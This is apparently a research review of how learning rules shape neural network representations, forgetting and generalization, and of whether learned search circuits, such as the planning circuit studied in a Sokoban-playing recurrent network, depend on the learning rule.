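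The size of the difference depends on the starting weights. If both weights start at 0.5, gradient descent ends near (0.70, 0.60) and the proportional rule near (0.70, 0.59). The results are close because the weights move only a short distance. Two rules that give nearly the same result in one experiment could therefore give very different results in another.

A learning rule can also prevent a network from learning some solutions. Suppose we add a second training example with inputs (0, 1) and target −1. Gradient descent reaches w1 = 1.5 and w2 = −1, which fits both examples. The proportional rule cannot move a weight past zero in small steps, because its changes shrink as the weight does. It ends near w1 = 1 and w2 = 0 and gets the second example wrong, although the architecture can represent a solution that fits both.

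### Update methods and forgetting

Pascanu and colleagues argue that a network's architecture limits which functions it can represent, and that the update method and the data further limit which of those functions training can reach. They give the example of recurrent networks, which can in principle carry out any computation, though gradients that fade over many time steps may keep training from finding some of those computations.

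The proportional rule is a simple case of a method they describe that scales each gradient by some power of the weight's size. They derived it from Power-propagation, an earlier technique for producing sparse networks, in which most weights stay so close to zero that engineers can delete them with little loss in performance. Training this way is slower and needs careful tuning, and they present it as an example of giving up speed to get a particular kind of solution.

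They concede that a change to the model could have the same effect as a change to the learning rule. In the two-weight example, we could write each weight as the square of another number and train those numbers by ordinary gradient descent. In the limit of small steps, the weights would then follow the proportional rule exactly, apart from the step size. So whether we attribute a bias to the architecture or to the learning rule is partly a matter of convention.

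Pascanu and colleagues' own experiments concern forgetting. Gradient descent changes each weight as if the others will stay fixed. In the two-weight example, raising w1 by 1 or w2 by 2 would correct the error, but doing both would make the output 4. Shampoo, an update method that approximates the curvature of the loss, partly accounts for how changing one weight alters the gradient for the others. Pascanu and colleagues argue that this avoids wasted movement, so the network stores each task in a smaller part of its activity and later tasks disturb it less.

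To test this, they trained small networks with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. They compared SGD, Shampoo and AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. They tuned the settings separately for each method and started all three from identical weights in each of ten runs. They stopped training on each task when test error was lowest, so that no method could gain an advantage by learning the current task for longer.

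At the end of training, Shampoo had the best average performance on the three tasks, which means it forgot less. In the network with 100 hidden units, activity also varied along fewer independent directions with Shampoo than with SGD or AdamW.

In another test, a two-layer network was trained for one pass on the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate did not help. With Shampoo, it still classified some of the earlier digits correctly, and its responses to different digits overlapped less.

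These results show that the update method can change how much a network forgets. They are weaker support for the explanation, because Pascanu and colleagues did not test whether the more compact activity caused the reduced forgetting. The networks were also tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as "more akin to thought experiments". Still, the results show a limit of the finding by Mingard and colleagues that different update methods mostly arrive at the same functions, since that comparison covered only one test set from a single task. Two networks that agree on that test set can differ in how well they keep what they know when they learn something else. Prospective configuration's advantage over backpropagation was also in keeping earlier learning.

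### Rules that replace the gradient

SGD, AdamW and Shampoo all start from the exact gradient. In *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) studied rules that replace that gradient. Their main tool is a kernel, which measures how much learning from one input changes the network's answer to another.

For gradient descent in the two-weight unit, the kernel is the sum of the products of matching inputs. It is 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 between the training example (2, 1) and itself, and 2×0 + 1×1 = 1 between (2, 1) and (0, 1). The answer to (0, 1) therefore rises a fifth as much as the answer to (2, 1), and ends at 0.40 when the answer to (2, 1) reaches 2. The proportional rule also multiplies each product by the matching weight. The ratio of the two kernel values still starts at a fifth, but it falls to about 1/400 as w1 outgrows w2,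 so the answer to (0, 1) hardly moves.

In a network with several layers, each layer adds its own term:

K(x, x′) = Σ_ℓ Φ_ℓ(x, x′) × G_ℓ(x, x′)

Here Φ_ℓ is the similarity between layer ℓ's activity for the two inputs. G_ℓ is the overlap between the true gradient signal from the layers above and the teaching signal that the rule delivers instead. If the rule's signal is unrelated to the gradient, G_ℓ is zero and learning in that layer does not help the network reduce its error.

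Bordelon and Pehlevan analyzed extremely wide networks in the "lazy" regime, where activity inside the network barely changes during training. In this regime, direct feedback alignment and a Hebbian rule that weights each example by its current error can use only the features in the last layer. Ordinary feedback alignment can use earlier layers too, but only to the extent that its backward weights happened to match the forward ones at the start. A network trained with one of these rules can therefore learn as if it were much shallower, even though it has the same architecture as one trained by gradient descent.

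In the "rich" regime, where activity changes a lot during training, the teaching signals in both kinds of feedback alignment come to agree better with the gradient, so earlier layers also contribute. Feedback alignment changed the network's features more when the backward weights initially matched the forward weights less closely. In a simulation with ten random training examples, its kernel matched the targets worse than any other rule's at the start, but better than gradient descent's by the end. The Hebbian network's features followed the statistics of the inputs instead of the task, and most of its useful learning happened in the last layer.

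The theory is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the simulations were small. But according to the theory, two rules could reach similar accuracy yet learn different things because they train different layers.

### The same answers from different hidden layers

Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020), in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, compared rules by placing them on a map with two dimensions. Their network has one hidden layer and linear units, and its output also feeds back to the hidden layer with a strength γ. To learn, it compares its activity in two states, one in which the output is free and one in which the output is held at the right answer. The weights into the output change by

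ΔW2 ∝ (y − ŷ)xᵀW1ᵀ + γ(yyᵀ − ŷŷᵀ)W2

where x is the input, y is the right answer and ŷ is the network's answer. If γ is close to zero, only the first term remains, and the rule is gradient descent. At γ = 1, it is contrastive Hebbian learning, a relative of equilibrium propagation. At γ = −1, feedback inhibits the hidden layer, which resembles predictive coding. Both terms vanish when ŷ equals y, so every value of γ stops changing the weights when the answers are right. The second dimension, η, adds a purely Hebbian change to the weights entering the hidden layer, or a reversed, anti-Hebbian change if η is negative.

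The task was to learn which of 15 properties each of eight living things has, including an oak, a pine, a rose, a robin and a salmon. Each living thing had its own input unit, so the inputs did not encode that an oak is more like a pine than like a robin. Any such similarity in the hidden layer had to come from learning the properties.

Many of the rules reached zero error but organized the hidden layer differently. Strong negative feedback made it emphasize the broadest distinction, between plants and animals, while strong positive feedback made it emphasize fine distinctions, such as oak versus pine. With strong Hebbian learning, the hidden layer did not reflect the category hierarchy at all. Networks trained with rules near gradient descent learned broad categories before narrow ones, as children do, and made some of the same temporary mistakes, such as predicting that worms have bones.

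Every network that reached zero error gave the same answers about all eight living things, so the differences between networks showed only when they had to learn something new. Cao and colleagues taught a network that an oak has some new property, changing only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output unit, and then tested which other living things the network assigned the property to. With gradient descent, the network eventually generalized according to the hierarchy, extending the property most strongly to the oak's close relatives. With positive feedback and a small anti-Hebbian term, the network had come to represent close relatives such as oak and pine as opposites, and its generalizations did not follow the hierarchy even at the end of training.

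*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024), by another group, found less difference between the same rules. It compared four of them with gradient descent, and they learned at different speeds but along the same "modes of variation", the main patterns linking inputs to outputs. An ordinary, fully connected network therefore failed to separate the systematic part of the data from the exceptions, whichever rule trained it.

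These findings are compatible because the data determined which distinctions the networks could learn, while the learning rule affected when they learned each one and how much the hidden layer emphasized it. Both studies used linear networks, which have far fewer ways to solve a problem than the networks in common use.

In a more recent comparison on realistic data, *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) trained networks to classify video clips with sound from three datasets. They kept the early processing of images and sound fixed, so the learning rules affected only the later layers. For the same amount of information about the right answer, networks trained with a local Hebbian rule kept less information about the input than those trained with either backpropagation or a form of target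 propagation with equally sparse connections. The Hebbian rule did not improve accuracy, which was slightly lower on some datasets.

But backpropagation came close to the Hebbian rule on this measure in a shallow network whose weights could not go negative, a restriction the Hebbian rule already obeys. This restriction may therefore explain much of the difference, just as the hexagonal patterns in simulated grid cells depended on a similar restriction.

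### Cutting off credit across time

*Beyond accuracy* (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) compares backpropagation through time (BPTT) with three more biologically plausible rules, keeping the data, objective and architecture fixed. All three rules ignore some of the ways a neuron's activity affects later events. One is e-prop, with feedback weights that copy the output weights. Another uses random feedback weights, and the third adds chemical signals between nearby neurons, which recover part of the missing information.

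The recurrent networks learned to recognize handwritten digits presented as a sequence, to generate a pattern over time, and to judge whether two cues separated by a delay were the same. Networks trained with the different rules reached mostly similar accuracy on the training data. On new data, accuracy dropped more for networks trained with the three plausible rules than for those trained with BPTT, and the size of the drop varied more between runs.

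The researchers traced this to the shape of the loss around the final weights. If the weights sit in a narrow valley, a small change to them raises the loss sharply, and new data can do much the same. In their experiments, the plausible rules tended to enter more sharply curved regions, and networks there generalized worse on average, although the relationship was loose.

They also proved a theorem about why this happens. A network trained with large steps cannot settle in a narrow valley of the loss, because each step jumps from one side to the other. The approximate rules move only partly in the direction of the gradient, so their steps along it are shorter and they can settle in narrower valleys. By the theorem, a rule that makes a fifth of BPTT's progress along the gradient at the same step size can settle where the loss curves up to five times as sharply. The proof assumes a network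 with one output that learns from one example at a time and has an error only at the last time step.

By the same formula, BPTT with a step five times smaller could settle in equally narrow valleys. Part of the gap may therefore reflect step size rather than the information that the plausible rules leave out. This would fit Liu and colleagues' 2025 comparison with monkey recordings, which found that smaller steps made BPTT's networks more like e-prop's. But networks with very similar activity can still differ in how well they perform on new data.

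### A skull drawn by two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives striking evidence that networks with identical behaviour can be organised differently inside. It compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running a network on every position produces the whole picture, which is a complete record of what the network does on that grid of inputs. Each neuron's outputs can be drawn as a picture in the same way, which makes it possible to see how the network builds up the image.

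One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the site randomly changed the networks behind them to produce the next set. The site's algorithm, NEAT, does not use gradients. It starts with very small networks and occasionally adds neurons and connections. Kumar and colleagues made the other network by rearranging the evolved one into ordinary layers, replacing its weights with random ones, and training it with SGD to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures look the same.

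The evolved network is symmetrical from its early layers, so the same computation draws the left and right sides of the skull. Separate neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. When the researchers varied some individual weights, the mouth opened wider or one eye closed, and the picture remained a skull. The SGD network has an irregular patchwork of patterns that becomes symmetrical only at the output. Varying its weights distorted the picture in ways that made no sense.

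Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network computes the same thing separately in several places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They suspect that large models have the same problem. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese all three times. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, perhaps because it had learned one general method, or perhaps because it had enough separate ones to cover more cases. These examples do not compare learning rules, so they cannot show that SGD was responsible.

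Even for the skull, the learning rule was only one of several differences between the two networks.

| | Evolved network | SGD network |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | None fixed; people chose pictures that interested them | Reproduce the skull |
| Order of learning | Symmetry, then a face, then the skull | The whole skull from the start |
| Architecture | Small and sparse, growing over time | Full size and densely connected from the start |
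| Learning rule | Random changes and human selection | Backpropagation and SGD |

Kumar and colleagues think that the order in which features appear and the lack of a fixed objective may matter most. Symmetry appeared by chance early in the skull's ancestry, and everything later built on it. They cite an earlier experiment in which NEAT had to reproduce Picbreeder images as explicit targets, without people guiding it. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, a possible sign of the same kind of disorder. If so, replacing SGD with evolution would not be enough to avoid the problem entirely when the target is fixed.

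### Wiring, depth and update method

In a June 2026 follow-up, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues separated some of these factors. They kept the evolved network's pattern of connections but replaced its adjustable weights with random ones and trained them with Adam. Many neurons then produced left-right symmetrical patterns, although the network was only partly organised and the result depended on the right settings. So some of the order in the evolved skull lies in its wiring, and a rule based on backpropagation can recover part of that order.

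They also found a way to get better wiring without evolution. During training, they compared the activity of the neurons in each layer, removed one of each pair that were too similar, and continued training. This reduced the skull network from 5,477 weights to 343 and produced clearer, more symmetrical parts. Three standard pruning methods did not, even when they left about the same number of weights, so the benefit came from which connections remained. Depth also mattered, as the skull was best organised with 12 layers and the organisation disappeared with 11 or 13.

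The update method had a smaller effect. Do and colleagues compared Adam with Muon, which adjusts the changes to a layer's weights to keep a few directions from dominating. Muon produced better-organised networks on all three Picbreeder images they used, and a more precise version of this adjustment improved them further. But Muon also reached a lower training loss, so its networks may be better organised because they fit the images more closely. Comparing the methods at equal loss would be more informative.

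In a separate test, the target was a combination of three striped patterns. SGD, Adam and Muon all did best at the same width and depth, but Muon produced organised networks most often and Adam least often. In this test, the architecture determined where organised networks were common, and the update method affected how often training found one.

The scoring gives some reason for caution. Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and asked an AI model to compare the pictures before and after. In their main text, they count a weight in the network's favour if the picture still shows the same thing, but in the prompt in their appendix, they ask whether the picture has changed meaningfully, so a "yes" would mean the opposite. A weight that does almost nothing could also count in the network's favour, because changing it would barely alter the picture. The images of the neurons' activity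 are better evidence than the scores.

Their theoretical explanation is also less secure than the experiments. According to it, nearly every solution is well organised at the best width and depth, but for a task with three parts the share in their own table is about 0.3%.

It is unclear how far this applies to larger networks. When Do and colleagues trained one network to draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, the organisation vanished, even with the same pruning. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that more examples might push a network toward one general method, but three pictures were not enough. The follow-up also tested only methods that use backpropagation's gradients, so nobody has yet shown whether a network trained with predictive coding or a reward-based rule would draw the skull in a more orderly way.

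### Effects of the rule so far

There is good evidence that a learning rule can change which layers learn, how the hidden layer groups inputs, how well a network generalizes and how much it forgets. Networks with the same starting weights forgot different amounts when only the update method differed, and rules that approximate the gradient changed generalization when everything else stayed fixed. The evidence is weaker that the rule affects whether a network develops orderly, reusable internal parts, because wiring, depth and the order of learning explain much of what first looked like an effect of SGD.

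The networks in these experiments classified, remembered or drew things, and none had to search by comparing possible actions before choosing one. Reusing one computation in many places might make a search circuit easier to learn, since search applies the same steps to many possible states, but the experiments didn't test that.

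## Whether search circuits depend on the learning rule

Backpropagation can produce a search circuit in a network that nobody designed to search. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. One careless push can make a level impossible to finish, so a network that solves hard levels has to consider moves far in the future.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

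Bush and colleagues studied a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of recurrent network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network's three layers run three times before each move. Each layer holds a grid of activity that lines up with the board and applies the same weights to every square. The network has no built-in game model or search procedure.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC for two billion moves. It earned 1 point for each box it put on a target and 10 for finishing a level, and lost 0.1 for every move. They then fitted probes, simple linear classifiers that use the network's activity at each square to predict which way a box will next leave that square. Together, these predictions form a plan. The probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 moves ahead, although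 half of the training levels can be solved in 30 moves or fewer.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so both groups also edited the plans. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player to reach the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long path for a box to reach its target. Without edits, the network took the short path. The researchers changed its activity so that it represented the short path as "never used" and the start of the long path as the way to go. After these edits, the player took the long path to the boxes in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited, and pushed the box along the long path in 56% to 81%. Random edits of the same size worked at most 34% of the time.

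Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar edits on difficult standard levels. An edit sent the box in the chosen direction 49% of the time, and in 82% of cases an edit worked for at least one of the three alternative directions. Edits that would have left a box stuck tended to fail. When the edits stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

The plans also became steadily better predictions of what the network went on to do when Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five moves of a level, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. In their pictures of these plans, several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They compare this to parallel bidirectional search, a standard way of finding a path by working from both ends.

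When it isn't forced to pause, the DRC sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses points for every move. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans were worse than usual when it began to circle and improved faster than usual while it circled. Forcing it to stand still for six moves at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Training apparently led the network to accept a small penalty in exchange for more time to compute.

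### How the network extends a plan

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, predicting how well each would turn out and choosing the best. They found no signal in the network that represented the value of a plan, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in this sense.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights and found that the network stores its plan in particular channels, each a layer of numbers covering the board. If the "right" channel is strongly active at a square, a box on that square will go right. Of the 96 channels that carry the network's memory, 59 hold parts of the plan. Erasing the values those 59 carried over from the previous move cut the share of levels solved by 58%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by about 10%.

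Small groups of weights build the plan in these channels. Some respond to boxes and targets and start a path beside them. Others copy activity from a square to its neighbour in the direction of travel, which lengthens the path, and weaker ones let the path turn a corner. If each pass lengthens a path by one square, connecting a box to a target eight squares away in the same row takes eight passes when the path grows only from the box, but four when it grows from both ends.

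Walls and other obstacles put negative activity into the channels. The weights that lengthen paths also carry this activity back along a blocked path, erasing its last few squares and letting another route emerge. If two routes from the same box survive, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route stays active. When the researchers removed the connections that carry this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active.

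So the network does represent competing routes, and the strength of a route's activity works as its score, which is enough for the network to count as a search circuit. The earlier study probably missed the score because it looked for a separate number attached to each whole plan. The 2025 paper calls the DRC a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that itself searches for ways to meet an objective.

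The score differs from the training reward, which penalizes every move, because the channels do not record how long a path is. The network usually chooses the shorter path only because it connects box and target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two paths. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other DRCs trained from different random starting points, so the circuit is not specific to one training run.

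### How general the search is

The circuit works on some problems quite unlike those in training. The DRC trained on ten-by-ten boards with four boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output layers, which accept only that size, with probes, and the rest of the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, some with three to four times the area and number of boxes. It solved zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, however much time it had to compute. In the 2025 study, multiplying the path-lengthening weights by 1.4 kept longer paths stable and let the network solve a 40-by-40 level.

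The DRC can also search for new goals, within limits. Moving a target changes where the backward search begins without changing any weights, much as in a route-finding program. But the destination always has to be a Sokoban target, and the weights that extend a path encode how boxes move in Sokoban. Neither group tried to give the network a different kind of goal, such as trapping a box in a corner. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a DRC that played a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

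Much of this reach comes from the architecture. The DRC uses the same weights on every square, so if it learns a rule for extending a path in one corner of the board, the rule works everywhere. A network with separate weights for each square, or a brain with separate synapses, would have to learn the rule again for each one.

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues reported evidence that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, also looks ahead. Bush and colleagues note that Jenner's team did not examine whether the network plans more broadly.

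### Searching graphs

Transformers lack the DRC's kind of recurrence and have more trouble with search. A standard test is graph connectivity, which means working out from a list of links whether one point can be reached from another. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found that small transformers can learn this with the right training examples, and identified how they do it. The activity for each point stores the set of points that can be reached from it, and successive layers merge these sets. On a chain of links A to B to C to D to E, one layer could add C to A's set and E to C's set, and the next could merge those two sets, so that A's set includes E. The distance covered grows exponentially with the number of layers. But the transformers had more difficulty learning the task as the graphs got larger, and making the models bigger did not help. They still struggled on larger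 graphs even when they could write out intermediate steps.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trace part of the difficulty to the training data. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve graphs whose points are up to 3^L links apart, so two layers can cover 9 links. Graphs within this limit push training toward the exact method, while graphs that exceed it push training toward a rule of thumb based on how many links each point has. When they removed the graphs that exceeded the limit, standard transformers also learned the exact method.

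Architecture also matters, as Cheng and Zhang (2026) showed in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* by comparing five versions of one small transformer. The model was given a list of statements such as "A is B" and asked which of two candidates a chain of them led to. One version answered immediately, one wrote out a proof first, and one had six blank positions to compute in. The other two fed their internal state back in six times before answering, and learned to do so without seeing any worked steps.

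All five trained on chains of three to six statements, and most did well within that range. On chains of seven to twelve, the two recurrent versions did best, and the version that wrote out proofs did worst. The others had learned shortcuts. For example, correct candidates tended to have fewer links pointing to them, and the version that answered at once and the one with blank positions relied heavily on this clue. When the researchers moved a few irrelevant links to make the clue misleading, both became much less accurate.

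In one recurrent version, Cheng and Zhang found a search circuit. They prepared pairs of problems that differed in a single pair of links and moved the internal state from one problem into the other at a chosen step. This changed the answer at early steps when the difference was near the start of the chain, but only at later steps when it was further along, as expected if the model follows the chain forward. Eight of the model's twenty components were enough to reproduce 91% of its answers on new, longer problems.

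A much larger recurrent language model, with 3.5 billion weights, also shows behaviour that looks like search. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the model first spreads its probability over several possible answers, then favours one, and in 32% of cases switches to another. Making the wrong answers easier to rule out shortened the exploration phase by 54%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Sokoban, because switching answers does not show that the model predicted the consequences of each one.

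All of these models were trained with backpropagation, including the ones that learned shortcuts. Whether a search circuit formed depended on the training examples and on whether the network could repeat a computation. These experiments did not vary the learning rule, so evidence of any effect it has must come from other experiments.

### Credit for steps that pay off later

The main reason to expect the learning rule to matter is that the steps of a search are useful only once the search is complete. For example, extending a path by one square does not help until the path connects to something. A network trained with a rule that cannot assign credit to early steps may fail to learn them.

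A small example, modelled on the backward half of the Sokoban circuit, shows how. A mark of strength s starts at a target at the end of a corridor. At every internal step, the mark moves one square toward the box and its strength is multiplied by a weight v. The mark should reach the box with strength 1, whether the target is two squares away or four. Training begins with s = 0.1 and v = 1, so the mark arrives much too weak.

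Backpropagation through all the steps can change both weights. With small updates, they end at s = 1 and v = 1, which gives the right answer at any distance. A truncated rule that sends the error back through only the last step cannot change s, because the target sent out its mark before that step. It can only raise v, and no value of v gives the right answer at both distances.

| Rule | s | v | Mark after 2 squares | After 4 squares | After 6 squares (not in training) |
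|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for every step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for the last step only | 0.1 | 1.86 | 0.34 | 1.19 | 4.1 |

The truncated rule reduces the error, but it settles on a solution that doesn't transfer to longer corridors, even though the network is capable of one that does. E-prop with feedback weights copied from the output would have the same problem here, because the target's mark affects the output only through other neurons.

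The Sokoban network is consistent with this argument, even though its plans reach further ahead than error signals could travel back in training. Taufeeque and colleagues trained it on stretches of 20 moves, and its plans reach 50 moves ahead. But the steps that matter for search are the internal ones. The network makes three passes through its layers for each move, so 20 moves contain 60 passes, which is plenty for building a plan.

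The network also learns to predict its future reward, and at the end of each 20-move stretch, training uses this prediction in place of the rewards still to come. Dopamine signals in the brain may play a similar role. A brain could therefore learn to plan far ahead without carrying error signals across the whole plan, but it would still need a way to assign credit to the internal steps.

### Shorter gradients on Sudoku

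Several groups have varied how many of a network's internal steps receive credit while keeping its computation the same. They did this to save computer memory, but the experiments come close to testing whether the learning rule affects search. The usual task is Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudoku puzzles that are difficult to solve without trial and error. It has about 1,000 training examples.

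Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, trained a two-layer network that works on a puzzle in cycles, each with six updates to a working memory followed by one update to its proposed answer. It runs three cycles before each comparison with the correct solution, and up to 16 such rounds per puzzle. The network solved 56.5% of test puzzles when training sent the error back through only the last memory update and the last answer update, and 87.4% when the error went back through all seven updates of the final cycle. The network's size and number of steps were the same in both cases.

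In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a network whose units each represent a puzzle cell and exchange messages with the units for the cells that constrain it. They kept the total number of rounds fixed and changed only how many of the last ones received credit. Crediting the last 24 rounds instead of the last 12 more than doubled the share of puzzles solved. The gap grew when the networks ran for more rounds at test, because those trained with longer credit made better use of the extra rounds. Longer credit also helped more when information needed more rounds to cross the puzzle. On 30-by-30 mazes, only the longest credit brought networks of every size above 99%.

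Salvatori and colleagues suggest that filling in the next cell may take more backtracking steps than the number that receive credit, which would leave the network with no useful signal to learn from. When they kept an explicit record between rounds of which digits the network had already ruled out in each cell, and trained it on these partial solutions, giving credit to only a few steps did much less harm.

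This suggests that intermediate objectives can make up for missing credit. If Marblestone and colleagues are right that the brain has many objectives, some of them could reward partial progress on a plan and make long chains of credit unnecessary.

These are the most direct signs that the learning rule can affect how well a network learns to solve problems by search, but neither paper examined the circuits. A network trained with short credit might learn a different method, or the same method less accurately. One clue comes from *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), which studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an earlier puzzle solver trained with the short form of credit. The model's activity has several resting states, some of which correspond to wrong solutions, and it tends to stay in the first one it reaches. That looks more like guessing than like comparing candidates.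 But the analysis did not include a version trained with longer credit, so the short credit may not be the cause.

### Blocking gradients from future words

Language models allow a related test. A transformer that predicts text handles one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, and later positions can use its activity at earlier ones. In ordinary training, errors at later tokens also change what the model computes at earlier ones. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) blocked this path, so that the computation at each position was trained to improve only the prediction made there. They call this myopic training.

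There are two possible explanations for why a model's activity often contains information about words it has not yet produced. The model might do work in advance that doesn't help the current prediction, which is called pre-caching. Or the features that help with the current word might happen to help with later ones too, which is called the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Myopic training helps separate the two because it removes the incentive for pre-caching, so the drop in performance measures how much the model depended on it.

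The first experiment used an invented task that requires preparation. At each position the model sees a random number and must usually either repeat it or apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and output the sum. A two-layer transformer does much better if it computes the function for each number when that number arrives. With ordinary training it did so, even when only 1% of positions asked for the sum. Its error was between 0.003 and 0.1, compared with 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. With myopic training the error was between 0.97 and 1.26, so the model learned little or nothing useful about the sums.

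The effect was small on real text. The 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so blocking the gradients removed only about 6% of the reduction in loss that the model got from context. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. However, Wu and colleagues started the Pythia runs from models that had already trained in the ordinary way, so part of the gap may come from disrupting preparation the models had already learned.

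Preparing a number for later is much simpler than search. Myopic training still sends errors back through all the layers at each position, so a search entirely within one position could form without credit from later tokens. But the experiment shows that cutting credit across time can completely remove an internal computation on a made-up task that requires preparation, yet barely matter on ordinary text, which can be handled without preparation. Hard planning problems seem more like the made-up task.

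### Settling as a kind of search

Networks that settle before they learn might avoid this problem. In O'Reilly's account, the two-way connections of the cortex let all its levels adjust to one another until they reach an interpretation that fits both sensory input and higher-level expectations. O'Reilly calls this "a powerful form of search through representation space". This search runs as a fast inner loop, while learning searches more slowly through possible synaptic strengths.

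Settling can solve problems that a network never trained on. In the two-weight chain that learned by predictive coding, an input of 1 produces an output of 2. If we instead fix the output at 1 and let the input move, the input settles at about 0.5. Settling can find an input for any output we choose without changing the weights, which is a simple form of retargeting. This is search in a very weak sense, because in such a small linear network only one input matches each output.

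*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) describes a system that learns to solve mazes from 1,000 solved examples. It learns an energy, which is a score that depends on which cells are marked as part of the route. To solve a new maze, it starts with every open cell marked, then repeatedly picks at random a cell whose mark it could switch to lower the energy, and switches it. In practice, each switch unmarks the cell at the tip of a dead end, so the dead ends shrink until only the route remains. This never took more than 290 switches.

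However, the method does not compare routes, and its energy is a poor measure of their quality. In every maze the researchers used for development, the maze with no route marked had a lower energy than the correct solution, so a program that found the lowest-energy state would get the answer wrong. The settling process succeeds because of where it starts and the order in which it moves.

Settling can also simplify credit assignment. If the weights and the input determine a single resting state, the steps that led to it don't matter, so a rule such as equilibrium propagation can compute its weight changes from the resting states alone. In the corridor example, we could let the marks settle, nudge the box's activity toward 1, and let the network settle again. If the backward connections matched the forward ones, the nudge would spread back along the corridor to the target, and s would get its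 share of the credit without any record of earlier steps.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model paper justified its short credit with a similar argument. But Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that the model ran for only a few steps before applying the rule, when its activity was probably still changing. The poor Sudoku results with short credit are therefore not evidence against using it in networks that do settle.

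*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) mentions Equilibrium Reasoners, an approach that trains networks to have puzzle solutions as their resting states. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (November 2026) reported a predictive coding network that learned Sudoku without sending gradients back through its settling process, and could use longer settling as extra computation. This result is evidence that a rule other than backpropagation through time can train a network to solve problems by repeated internal steps, but it doesn't yet show that the network contains a search circuit.

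The main danger in settling is getting stuck in a wrong answer, as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model does. Retrying with added noise helps. Salvatori and colleagues ran their network 64 times on each puzzle with random disturbances and kept the answer with the highest confidence, which raised its score on Sudoku-Extreme to 99.9%. A program the researchers wrote compared the answers. A brain that planned by settling would need its own way to generate alternatives and choose between them.

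### Models of prefrontal cortex

Planning in people depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex, which several modellers have represented as a recurrent network. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues described a model that acquired a second learning algorithm, which let it adapt to new tasks through changes in its activity alone once its weights were fixed. Recurrent networks built by Kristopher Jensen and colleagues have learned to plan.

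These models support the idea that a slow learning rule can build a circuit that runs a more sophisticated algorithm than the rule itself. But both groups trained their networks by backpropagation, so the models show what a recurrent circuit can do once it has the right weights, not whether the prefrontal cortex's learning rule would produce them.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained the same network on one planning task under several learning rules and then compared the resulting circuits. The closest experiments are the Sudoku studies, which varied how far credit travels but measured only the results, and the work of Cheng and Zhang, who found the circuits but varied the architecture instead of the learning rule.

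*Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding* (2026) has the cleanest comparison of learning rules. It trained one recurrent model with four rules, including full backpropagation through time, a version that assigns credit over only one time step, and predictive coding. Each run started from the same weights, so any difference in performance came from the rule. But the paper compared only performance, not the circuits the model learned, and its tasks, which include predicting the motion of a tiny drone, do not require planning.

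Portes and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a cursor task and used the networks' activity to tell learning rules apart, but the task needs control and little foresight. Tang and colleagues trained networks to do path integration, including one with credit for only one step. That network still developed hexagonal patterns, though they were less regular than with full credit. Tracking position may be useful for planning a route, but the network did not have to plan one.

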